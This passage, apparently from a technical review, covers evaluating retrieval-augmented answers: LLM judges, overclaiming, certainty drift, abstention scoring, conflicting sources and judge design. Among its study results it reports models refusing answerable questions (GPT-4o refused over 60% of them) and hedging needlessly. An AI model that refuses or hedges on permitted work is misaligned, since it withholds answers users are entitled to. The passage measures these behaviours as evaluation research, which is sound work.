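| Whether it warrants the claim at full strength, with the five axes named | 24.5% | 0.75 |
| Whether it warrants the claim exactly as worded, with no axes named | 24.5% | 0.75 |
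| Whether it supports the claim, with attention to irrelevant matters such as fluency | 50.9% | 0.48 |

Asking the judges about strength instead of support cut violations from 374 to 194. The other two prompts were controls. One asked about strength without naming the axes and worked equally well, so the judges did not need to know the benchmark's categories. The other asked about fluency, using the same answer labels as the strength prompts, and did slightly worse than the ordinary prompt, so the labels did not cause the improvement. An evaluator who uses an LLM judge can get most of this benefit by changing only the question.

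### Why ties count as violations

The MVR counts a pair as a violation even when the judge gives both claims the same score. Wang and colleagues argue that a tie shows no preference for the careful wording, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to rank, filter or repair answers. They also count a pair as a violation if the judge refuses or returns an unreadable reply.

The MVR also counts pairs in which a judge gives both claims the same label, so an MVR of 47.2% doesn't mean that the judges preferred the overclaim in nearly half of the pairs. A judge that gave every claim the same label would have an MVR of 100%, even though it never preferred an overclaim.

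The violation rate for the prompt that named the axes depends heavily on how ties are counted. Claims could score only 1 or 0 with that prompt, so the average gap equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in reverse order. The judges put 598 of the 792 pairs (0.755) in the right order, and the average gap was 0.754, so only about one pair can have been in reverse order. The other 193 violations must have been ties or unusable replies. Counting each of those as half a violation would give a rate of about 12%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

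A tie can still be a serious mistake, because the judge may have accepted both claims, including the overclaim, or rejected both, including the sound one. The MVR does not distinguish these errors, so anyone choosing a judge should count them separately.

Oddly, a program that only measured how many words the claim shared with the passage had an MVR of 32.8%, better than the LLM judges with the ordinary prompt. Ties probably explain this too, because word overlap gives a finely graded score that seldom ties, and careful claims tend to reuse the passage's words. But the program barely separated the two claims, as the average gap between their scores was only 0.07.

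Another program lowered the score when a claim dropped a "may", a date or a range that was in the passage. Its MVR was 23.2%, about the same as that of the LLM judges with the better prompts, though its designers wrote it with the five axes in mind. It still failed on 43.6% of the pairs about time and 35.0% of those about numbers. With the ordinary prompt, the LLM judges also did worse on time, numbers and modality than on relation, where a single word such as "causes" often reveals the overclaim.

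Wang and colleagues chose passages with a clear limit to what they support, so the rates measure how judges handle such cases, not how often RAG systems overclaim.

### Certainty added in rewriting

Models often change the certainty of a text when they paraphrase it. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that listed lung disease as one possible explanation for an unusual space behind the breastbone. A small Qwen model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause.

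In the study, five models rewrote 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. They were asked to paraphrase each sentence, rewrite the scientific ones as if for The New York Times, or simplify the medical ones for a patient. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its rewrite, without being told which was which, and rated on a five-point scale which sounded more certain. It did this twice, with the texts in opposite orders. The table shows the share of rewrites that changed the certainty in either direction.

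| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific sentences, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama did both about equally often, and on the radiology sentences Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

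People find these differences hard to judge. When 129 annotators compared the certainty of 240 pairs of texts, they agreed only weakly (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25). GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the average opinion better than a typical annotator did (a Kendall's tau of 0.47 against 0.34), so it is a reasonable substitute for one annotator. But the 75% includes many changes that another reader might not notice, since even a "slight" difference counts.

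The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. Random mistakes by the judge would produce increases and decreases about equally often. The judge could also mistake a model's fluent style for certainty, but then it should have found mostly increases for all five models, and it didn't.

Larger models had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the sentences it rewrote as news, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The largest GPT-5.4 model did slightly worse than the smallest. The demands of journalism may explain some of these changes. By the same measure, human-written news reports of the same findings differed in certainty 23.9% of the time, though their writers had different information and aims.

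Telling the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the same certainty reduced the average rate of certainty changes in news rewrites from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases and decreases in certainty then roughly balanced, so an average certainty score would have looked almost perfect even though about four in ten rewrites were still wrong. Evaluators should therefore report overclaims and needless hedges separately.

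A RAG answer also rewrites its passages, though these experiments involved neither questions nor retrieval. In the test closest to RAG, the models paraphrased, simplified or summarised whole abstracts. They changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Belem and colleagues had not checked this version of the measure against human judgments.

Systems that summarise passages before writing the answer may be more likely to overstate the evidence. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences and then repeatedly paraphrased its own output, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. For scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first round.

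### Passages that overclaim

An answer can match its passage and still overclaim if the passage itself overclaims. Systems often retrieve only the abstract of a scientific paper because the full text is behind a paywall. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result in different sections. In six of the journals, in fields such as health, chemistry and electronics, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, so reading only the abstract would give too confident an impression. The exceptions were the humanities and social science journals. All eight journals belong to one publisher, and Thelwall did not compare the model's ratings with human ones because he wanted to know how a language model would read the papers.

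*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding such overclaims within a paper. The tool takes a claim from the abstract or introduction, looks for evidence in the rest of the paper, and gives an overstatement score from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). A graded score suits the problem because these claims are rarely outright false. The automated scores agreed fairly well with two human raters (alpha = 0.62), but the comparison covered only 30 claims.

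Under the criterion used here, an answer may be worded as strongly as the retrieved passages, so it passes even if it repeats an overconfident abstract. Retrieving the discussion section along with the abstract would help expose the overconfidence.

### Needless hedging

A model could satisfy ForceBench's rule by hedging everything, since the rule only forbids claims from exceeding their evidence, but its answers would be much less useful. If the model uses "may" for both a well-established dose limit and a speculative benefit, the reader can't tell which to rely on. A vague limit of "around 100 mg" could lead someone to take 120 mg.

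*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a harmless case in which DeepSeek-V3.1 had to choose the better way to bring on a sneeze. It correctly chose looking towards sunlight and gave the same answer in repeated runs, but it wrote "I think" and "not completely confident". This wording was weaker than both its internal confidence and the facts justified.

GRADE is a widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, and *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) matches the wording of a review's findings to that rating. If the evidence that a treatment causes a large reduction is of high certainty, the review should say the treatment "results in" a large reduction. If the certainty is moderate, it should say "likely results in", and if low, "may result in". By this standard, writing "may" when certainty is high is as wrong as omitting it when certainty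 is low. More than 60% of the people surveyed found the wording for these three levels acceptable.

ForceBench doesn't test for needless hedges, and it rejected candidates that claimed too little. But its prompt with the named axes has the judge first state the strongest claim that the passage warrants. An evaluator could then check whether the answer claims more or less than that. These studies don't show how reliably judges would do this. Some LLM judges also mark hedged answers down, so a developer who relies on their scores may remove hedges that the evidence requires.

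More hedging is also a poor way to fix overclaiming. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes matching a claim to its evidence as adjusting together the claim's strength, its scope and how definitely it is stated. Adding "may" to a claim about all patients doesn't help if the study included only children. The paper applies the same requirement to what a text implies, for instance through its title. An answer headed "How drug Z prevents strokes" would overclaim even if every sentence below the heading were careful. If the passages leave the question open altogether, the model should say so rather than offer a hedged guess.

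### The wording of the drug Z answer

For each passage about drug Z, the table shows wording that is too strong, wording that matches the passage, and wording that is too weak. The sentences marked (a) and (b) come from the original answer.

| Passage | Too strong | Matches the passage | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, observational study | (a) Drug Z prevents strokes in older adults | In an observational study, people over 65 who took drug Z had fewer strokes | Drug Z might have something to do with strokes |
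| P2, randomised trial | A trial proved that drug Z has no effect on strokes | A trial found no significant difference in strokes | A trial perhaps found little about strokes |
| P3, leaflet | (b) The highest daily dose is 100 mg | A 2020 leaflet gives a limit of 100 mg a day | The limit may be somewhere around 100 mg a day |

Sentence (a) overclaims on the relation axis because it presents an association as prevention. Sentence (b) passed the ordinary grounding check but overclaims on time because it presents a dated leaflet as current. ForceBench would count (b) as an overclaim only if the passage itself gave the date, because it excludes source age as a separate matter.

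The weak sentence about the dose has both faults, because it is vague about the number and still presents the limit as current.

Strictly, (c), "It is taken with food", also leaves out the leaflet's date. Requiring a date in every sentence would make answers tedious, so a sensible rule is to require one only when the fact could well have changed and a reader might act on it, as with a dose limit. Under that rule, (c) passes. For sentence (d), on the approval in 2011, there is no passage to judge the wording against, and adding "probably" would not fix that.

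## When the evidence is missing or conflicting

The user asked two questions about drug Z, and the passages answer only one. The leaflet gives a maximum daily dose, although that figure is outdated. The observational study and the randomised trial have conflicting results on whether the drug prevents strokes, yet the system answered that it does. The passages don't support a definite yes or no, so an evaluator also has to judge whether the system should have given one and how it should have handled the disagreement.

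### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved passages as sufficient for a question if and only if there is a plausible answer given the information in them. A plausible answer is one that could answer the question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a place. Passages are insufficient if they are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passages add that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, they become sufficient.

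To judge sufficiency, an evaluator compares the passages with the question, rather than with a claim as in grounding. The evaluator can therefore do this before the system has answered, and without a reference answer. Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human sufficiency labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases.

Sufficient passages can still be false. The leaflet is sufficient for the dose question, although the limit has changed. Combining sufficiency with the system's response gives six outcomes:

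| Passages | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | No fault | The writing model's fault, unless it accurately repeated a false passage | The writing model's fault |
| Insufficient | Disputed: the model may have known the answer or guessed it | The writing model's fault for answering, though the search or the collection also fell short | Right for the writing model; the search or the collection fell short, unless nobody knows the answer |

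Sentences (a), on strokes, and (b), on the dose, are both wrong answers. The passages retrieved for (a) were insufficient to answer the question, while those for (b) were sufficient and the error came from the collection itself.

### What models did in 2024

Joren and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 27B on three sets of questions. In one set, Musique, 55.4% of the questions came with passages that didn't contain enough information to answer them. When the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. They also made errors when the passages were sufficient.

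Retrieval also made the models abstain less often. Claude's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without passages to 52% with them, Gemini's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. But part of the fall is intended, since a model that has found the answer should give it. These overall rates don't separate the two effects.

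The models still answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the passages were insufficient. They had learned many of the answers in training. In other cases, the question had only two possible answers, such as yes or no, or it was ambiguous and the model happened to choose the intended meaning. Sometimes the automatic label was wrong.

A system that abstained whenever its passages were insufficient would lose all these right answers. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to predict errors, and had the system abstain when an error seemed likely. Among the answers the system still gave, the share that were right rose by up to 10%, but the method did not help Gemma on Musique, where the model was seldom right anyway.

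### Newer models

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models from 2025 and later on answerable and unanswerable questions. The table shows how often four of them correctly abstained on unanswerable questions and, in the last column, how often they attempted answerable ones.

| Model | Abstained, no retrieval | Abstained, one search | Abstained, repeated searches | Answerable questions attempted, one search |
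|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0% | 60.3% | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 95.1% |

Here a single search made the models better at abstaining. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2024 result, because these columns count only unanswerable questions, so a model gets no credit for abstaining when it should have answered. Repeated searching undid part of the gain, perhaps because more passages on the right topic look like more evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most reliably, but left about a fifth of the answerable questions unanswered. Most of the models tested are their makers' smaller ones, and larger models may do better.

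Some responses denied the question's premise instead of answering or abstaining, for instance by stating that an event had not happened. Premise denials made up 13.8% of responses to unanswerable questions after one search. They are a separate error, because passages that don't mention an event give no reason to think it didn't happen.

Models usually abstain when the retrieved passages are clearly irrelevant. In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), three models received five irrelevant documents per question. GPT-5-nano correctly classified 94% of the questions as unanswerable, and the other two models did so for more than 99%.

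Subtler gaps are much harder for models to handle. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that leading models answered well and introduced a defect into the question or its passages, such as a missing fact, a contradiction or a false premise. To pass, a model had to refuse and give the right reason. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score with one document, 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with several, where the best score was DeepSeek-R1's 47.4%. Because refusing for the wrong reason counted as a failure, these figures understate how often models noticed a problem.

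Instructions to abstain also have limits. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that they work for small models when the evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. To create misleading evidence, the researchers replaced the right answer in one passage with a false one and added four passages that contained no answer. The benchmark counts only abstention as correct, which is a lot to ask because nothing in the passages contradicts the false answer, and a model could detect the problem only from its own knowledge. The context even counts as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition.

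### Scoring abstention

Many tests reward guessing because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it abstains on those 40 and 70 on average if it guesses, though guessing also produces an average of 30 wrong answers.

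Now let each wrong answer cost k points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

E = p − k(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if E is above 0, which means

p > k / (1 + k)

| Penalty k | Answer only if confidence is above | Expected score if the model guesses | Score if it abstains on the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 |
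| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | −200 | 60 |

Pham and Tran use a penalty of k = 1, so their system should answer only when it is more likely right than wrong. A medical service might choose k = 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the required confidence in the model's instructions. For a required confidence t, the penalty is k = t / (1 − t). The paper lists penalties of 1, 2 and 9 for confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 90%, but the formula gives 3 for 75%, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to about 67%.

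The choice of penalty can change which system ranks first. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports how often three commercial systems abstained and how often they were right when they answered. The last two columns are calculated from those rates for 100 questions.

| System | Abstained | Right when answering | Score, k = 0 | Score, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI RAG | 3.3% | 98.0% | 94.8 | 87.0 |
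| Gemini RAG | 0.2% | 97.0% | 96.8 | 84.8 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 11.1% | 97.5% | 86.7 | 77.8 |

Gemini leads when errors carry no penalty, and OpenAI leads when the scoring rule requires 80% confidence. CustomGPT.ai comes last in both cases. It abstained more than three times as often as OpenAI's system but didn't make fewer errors (2.2% of all questions compared with 1.9%).

The formula treats all abstentions alike, whether or not the passages contained the answer. In Muhamed and colleagues' single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered. Evaluators should report both rates, because a single score would hide this pattern.

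A penalty also works only if the model can tell how likely it is to be right. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models for their confidence, the models gave the maximum in more than 73% of responses, although only 40–69% of them were correct. A model that always reports full confidence will answer everything, however large the penalty.

### True answers without evidence

Suppose the user had asked when drug Z was approved. None of the passages gives the date, but the model answers "2011", which is correct. Researchers disagree about whether this is a success.

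Qiu and colleagues let their system answer only when the retrieved passages support the answer. This protects readers who need to check the answer.

Joren and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that the model should ideally answer correctly whenever the passages and its own knowledge together are enough. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) likewise counts it as over-refusal when irrelevant passages lead a model to decline a question it could have answered from memory.

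Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, distinguish knowledge from luck. Their training method sorts questions into four groups:

| | Passages contain the answer | Passages do not |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Reward the true answer | Reward the true answer and reject "I don't know" |
| Model does not know it | Reward the true answer | Reward "I don't know" and reject even the true answer |

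To find out whether the model can reliably answer a question from memory, the researchers ask the question several times without passages and check whether the share of correct answers exceeds a threshold. If a drug was approved in 2011, a model that answers "2011" nine times out of ten can reliably recall the date, whereas one that answers "2011" once and gives nine other years was right by luck.

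The method helped, but models trained with it still guessed a lot. With Qwen3-8B, a score combining the quality of answers and abstentions was 0.545, up from 0.465 with the best earlier method. But the model abstained on only 41% of the questions that neither source could answer.

Lucky guesses are common enough to matter. Without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B was 19.8% accurate on *DeclineCraft*'s unanswerable questions, even though the reference answers came from pages published after its knowledge cut-off. Someone who saw only those correct answers might conclude that the model was well informed.

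In training, it makes sense to reject a guess that happens to be true, because rewarding it would teach the model to guess again, and most such guesses are wrong. An evaluator scoring many questions doesn't need to identify lucky guesses, because a penalty for errors offsets them on average. With an error penalty of k = 1, a guess with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

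The same reasoning supports answering from reliable memory. If a model is right 95% of the time on such questions, answering is worthwhile even at k = 9. The reader still can't verify the date from the passages, so the answer should make clear where it comes from, as in "The retrieved documents don't give the approval date. From general knowledge, it was 2011." But if the operator has told the system to use only the passages, even this answer breaks the instructions.

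Neither retrieved passages nor a model's memory should be trusted automatically. Pham and Tran gave models the same questions with either right or wrong information, and scored them by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. With a Qwen model, the methods that relied on the supplied information scored 64 to 72 when it was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. Methods that started from the model's memory didn't score nearly as low when the information was wrong, but they did worse when it was right. How much a system should rely on retrieved passages therefore depends on how often the passages in its collection are right.

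### Saying which part is missing

When the passages answer only part of a question, abstaining on the whole question withholds the part they do answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses three-part questions, and the supplied material often covers only one or two of the parts. A student might ask whether a foreign degree qualifies, what English score the university requires and whether a 70% average is enough. If the material covers the first two parts, a good answer gives them and makes no claim about the third.

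The pilot study used 30 cases and sampled five answers to each. Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. These rates fell to 0% and 6% when the prompt included one more sentence telling the model to use only the material and say which parts it didn't cover. With that sentence, Llama withheld 7% of the answers it could have given.

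Most of the remaining faults were overclaims in the covered parts, such as changing "most programmes require 6.5" to "the score needed is 6.5". The measured rate depended heavily on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5, judging its own answers, found an added claim in 2% of the covered parts, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 17%. By either count, the instruction worked much better against invented answers than against overclaims.

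Ordinary grounding metrics can underrate a good partial answer. Mohammadi ran RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, on 20 responses. None got full marks for faithfulness, though Mohammadi had found no unsupported claims in five of them. RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as a statement unsupported by the passages.

An abstention is more useful if the model also tells the user what is missing, and larger models don't automatically do this better. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model trained to refuse unanswerable questions and explain the problem. It matched or beat much larger models that had no such training.

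### Missing and conflicting evidence

Joren and colleagues count contradictory passages as insufficient. In RefusalBench, a model must refuse if one passage gives a company's revenue as $10 million and another as $12 million. In LIT-RAGBench, Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction and abstained, while many other models relied on a single source. But a flat refusal leaves out the disagreement, which the user would probably want to know about. An answer such as "One report gives $10 million and another $12 million" is fully grounded and shows the user what to check.

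Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, separate the two situations numerically. A small language model gives each passage an evidence score e for each of M possible answers. The passage's support b for an answer, and its ignorance u, are

b = e / S and u = M / S

where S is the sum of the passage's scores plus M. The conflict between two passages is the support of one for each answer multiplied by the support of the other for each different answer, all added up.

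If the possible answers are "yes" and "no", and one passage scores 8 for "yes" while the other scores 8 for "no", then S is 10 for each passage. Each therefore has support of 0.8 for its answer and ignorance of 0.2. Their conflict is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and their joint ignorance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Two irrelevant passages would score 0 for both answers, giving a joint ignorance of 1 and no conflict.

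The system then answers directly, explains the disagreement or abstains. On a set of ambiguous questions, it handled 51.2% of conflicts properly, compared with 35.2% for an earlier method. The system still depends heavily on the small model scoring the passages sensibly.

### The CONFLICTS benchmark

How a good answer handles a disagreement between sources depends on why they disagree. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions and retrieved an average of 9.2 Google results for each. Two annotators independently labeled the type of conflict and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. An LLM judge was then used to check whether models' answers handled each type of conflict appropriately. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 89 of 100 answers.

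The last two columns show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in thinking mode, did the right thing with an ordinary prompt and with one that named the type. The researchers reported the last two types together.

| Type | Questions | What the answer should do | Ordinary prompt | Told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer plainly, without adding doubt | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the compatible answers, without presenting a debate | 83.3% | 94.7% |
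| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the newest source; mentioning older figures is optional | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source | 74.2% | 80.3% |

Sources can disagree about whether public transport is faster than driving and all be right, because it depends on the city. The number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage changes over time, so the answer should use the newest source. Whether fasting helps people with diabetes is contested, so the answer should present both sides.

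The model did worst on contested questions, where it often gave only one view or strongly favoured one. A grounding check would rarely catch this. With the ordinary prompt, the model's answers scored 96.2% for grounding, but only 68.3% handled the conflict properly. On questions without a real conflict, the model often expressed unwarranted doubt.

Asking the model to identify the type before answering raised its score on contested questions from 36.2% to 73.3%. However, even the best model in the 2025 study identified the type correctly only 65.3% of the time.

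In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in October 2026 on 406 of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 70.0% of the types, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same questions. Removing publication dates made no significant difference, apparently because phrases in the text such as "as of" and "former" also show that a source is old.

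Khatri and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers again. With an ordinary prompt, 87.9% of its answers handled the conflict properly, whereas the 2025 study reported 65.7% for that model without thinking. The model was nominally the same, so the difference isn't evidence that newer models are better. Khatri and colleagues note that their judge was more lenient, and Google may also have changed the model. Telling the model the true conflict type helped according to both of their judges, but telling it a predicted type helped according to only one. The benefit of identifying the conflict first is therefore less certain than the 2025 results suggest.

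### Weighing the studies of drug Z

Under the CONFLICTS scheme, the two drug Z studies would probably count as conflicting research outcomes, which call for a neutral summary. An answer that gave both results equal weight would pass. That is better than citing only the observational study, but the reader also needs to know that the trial is much better evidence about cause and effect because it was randomised. In the observational study, the people who took the drug may have been healthier to begin with.

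A rule based on the sources' dates or reputations can't replace this reasoning. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses between factual sources by scoring them on five criteria, with the most weight on authority and recency. Its choices matched human ones in 82.7% of 200 cases. For drug Z, preferring the newer source would mean choosing the 2023 trial. If the observational study had come out later, the same rule would have meant choosing the weaker evidence.

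The trial doesn't settle the question either. Suppose half of its 900 participants took the drug and 5% of the others had a stroke. If the drug had no effect, each group would have about 22 strokes. If it prevented a fifth of them, the treated group would have about 18. A difference of four or five strokes could easily be due to chance, so both studies could be accurate.

A corrected answer reports both studies and explains why they carry different weight:

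> These sources do not settle whether drug Z prevents strokes in older adults. In a 2019 observational study of 4,200 people over 65, those who took it had about 20% fewer strokes, but the study could not show that the drug was the reason [P1]. A 2023 randomised trial, a stronger test of cause and effect, found no significant difference among 900 people over 65 [P2]. A 2020 leaflet gives a limit of 100 mg a day [P3]. The sources include nothing more recent on the dose, but a pharmacist or doctor can confirm the current limit.

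The answer correctly opens with "These sources do not settle" rather than "Nobody knows", because larger trials outside the collection found no protective effect. The corrected answer still can't give the 75 mg limit, but it now warns the user that the leaflet's figure may be out of date.

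## Checking the criteria separately and reporting the results

Under one rubric in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), an LLM judge gives an answer a single score from 1 to 5 for covering the essential points of a reference answer "without introducing inaccuracies, omissions, or hallucinated information". A score of 2 might mean that the answer is false, incomplete or partly invented.

Each criterion needs different evidence, so asking for a separate verdict on each is not enough. A judge that sees the 2020 leaflet may accept 100 mg as the true limit for drug Z, and a judge that sees the approval date in a reference answer may not notice that no retrieved passage gives it.

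### What each judge should see

| Criterion | Show the judge | Leave out | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding and unsupported claims | One claim and all the retrieved passages | Reference answer, web search | Passing (d), the 2011 approval, because it is true |
| Citation support | One sentence and the passage it cites | The other passages, reference answer | Passing (c), taken with food, because the leaflet supports it, although the answer cites P1 |
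| Factual correctness | One claim, the question and a current reference answer | Retrieved passages, citations | Passing (b), the 100 mg limit, because the old leaflet agrees |
| Completeness | The question, the whole answer and a list of nuggets | Retrieved passages | Crediting the answer with the randomised trial because the judge has just read about it in P2 |
| Strength of wording | The original sentence and the passages, with their caveats | Reference answer | Passing "prevents" if later research proved it right, although these passages don't show it |
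| Sufficient context | The question and all the retrieved passages | The answer, reference answer | Taking a confident answer as a sign that the passages settle the question |

The grounding judge usually doesn't need the question, because the claim has already been rewritten to make sense by itself. The wording judge needs the original sentence, since the extractor may have dropped a date or a hedge such as "may". No judge should see which system wrote the answer or what another judge decided. The table omits citation faithfulness because no judge can determine it by reading.

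A judge checking one criterion sometimes needs a small part of the evidence that the evaluator would otherwise withhold. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had judges rate short texts that models had written from structured data. They did not show the fluency judge the data, so it could not mark a text down for getting a fact wrong. They did give it the names from the data so that it knew which unusual names to expect.

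### Passages and reference answers

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested what happens when a judge does not see the retrieved passages. In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a RAG system replied that its passages did not give enough information. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

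On 1,100 human-labelled claims, three judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.57–0.59 without the source document and 0.78–0.80 with it. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it did worse without the document than the cheapest judge did with the document.

Adding a reference answer had opposite effects on two kinds of task. The table gives balanced accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

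| What the judge saw besides the output | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For news, the reference was a human-written summary. The judge flagged 70% of the correct sentences when it had both the article and the reference, compared with 31% when it had only the article. It apparently treated facts missing from the reference as errors, although two good summaries of an article can include different facts.

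The second column is weak evidence for giving a grounding judge the reference too. In that dataset the right answer is also the one that the source supports, so a judge of grounding and a judge of truth would return the same verdicts. The test therefore can't show how a reference would affect the verdict on a claim like (d), which is true but not in the passages. A long RAG answer is also more like a summary than a one-word reply.

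The judge needs the same passages that the system used. It raised 20.9 false alarms per sound answer when given passages from a different question, compared with 12.4 when given no passages and 7.5 when given the right ones. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the right source did much less damage, reducing the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points.

The judge doesn't need most of a long source to find errors. When it saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about a tenth of the text, it found 98% as many errors as with the full source, though with slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and making the judge cite one for every error it reported cut false alarms from 3.4 to 2.9 per sound answer and barely reduced the number of errors found.

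### One prompt or several

People who grade several qualities at once tend to let their impression of one affect the others, which psychologists call the halo effect. LLM judges may do the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for the effect in essay scoring, but whether the models seemed more prone to it than people depended on the essay set and how the scores were calibrated.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared using one prompt for all criteria with using a separate prompt for each. Three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, graded nine sets of material both ways, including essays, chatbot replies and answers to open questions. Of the 27 comparisons with human labels, 16 showed no difference large enough to matter in practice and seven were inconclusive. The single prompt was significantly better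 in two and significantly worse in two.

Both gains, of about six points, were on essays by language learners. The losses, of about five points, were on chatbot replies and answers to open questions, which are closer to RAG. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the evidence for the gains was strong. Separate prompts required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much with the GPT and Gemini judges, because a judge writes out its reasoning on every criterion either way.

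*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work on essays and instruction-following in which judges tended to agree more with people when each criterion had its own prompt. Separate prompts therefore have a modest advantage at best when every criterion uses the same material.

For RAG answers, the better reason to separate the prompts is that the criteria require different material. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test this, since their judges saw the same text in both versions. A single prompt for grounding and correctness would have to contain both the passages and the reference, so the judge could use the reference to decide grounding or the passages to decide correctness. Grounding and wording both depend on the passages, so one prompt can ask for both verdicts. Completeness and correctness need their own prompts.

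### When the judge disagrees with the reference

An evaluator can keep the passages from a correctness judge, but not what the judge model learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges follow a reference answer that contradicts what they know:

1. They took questions with known answers and replaced each reference with a false one of the same type, such as another person's name.
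2. For each question they prepared two answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one.
3. The judge graded both answers against each reference. It was supposed to accept whichever answer matched the reference it had been given.

These are the results on science questions when the false reference was picked at random from the other answers in the dataset:

| Judge | Accuracy with the true reference | Accuracy with the false reference |
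|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

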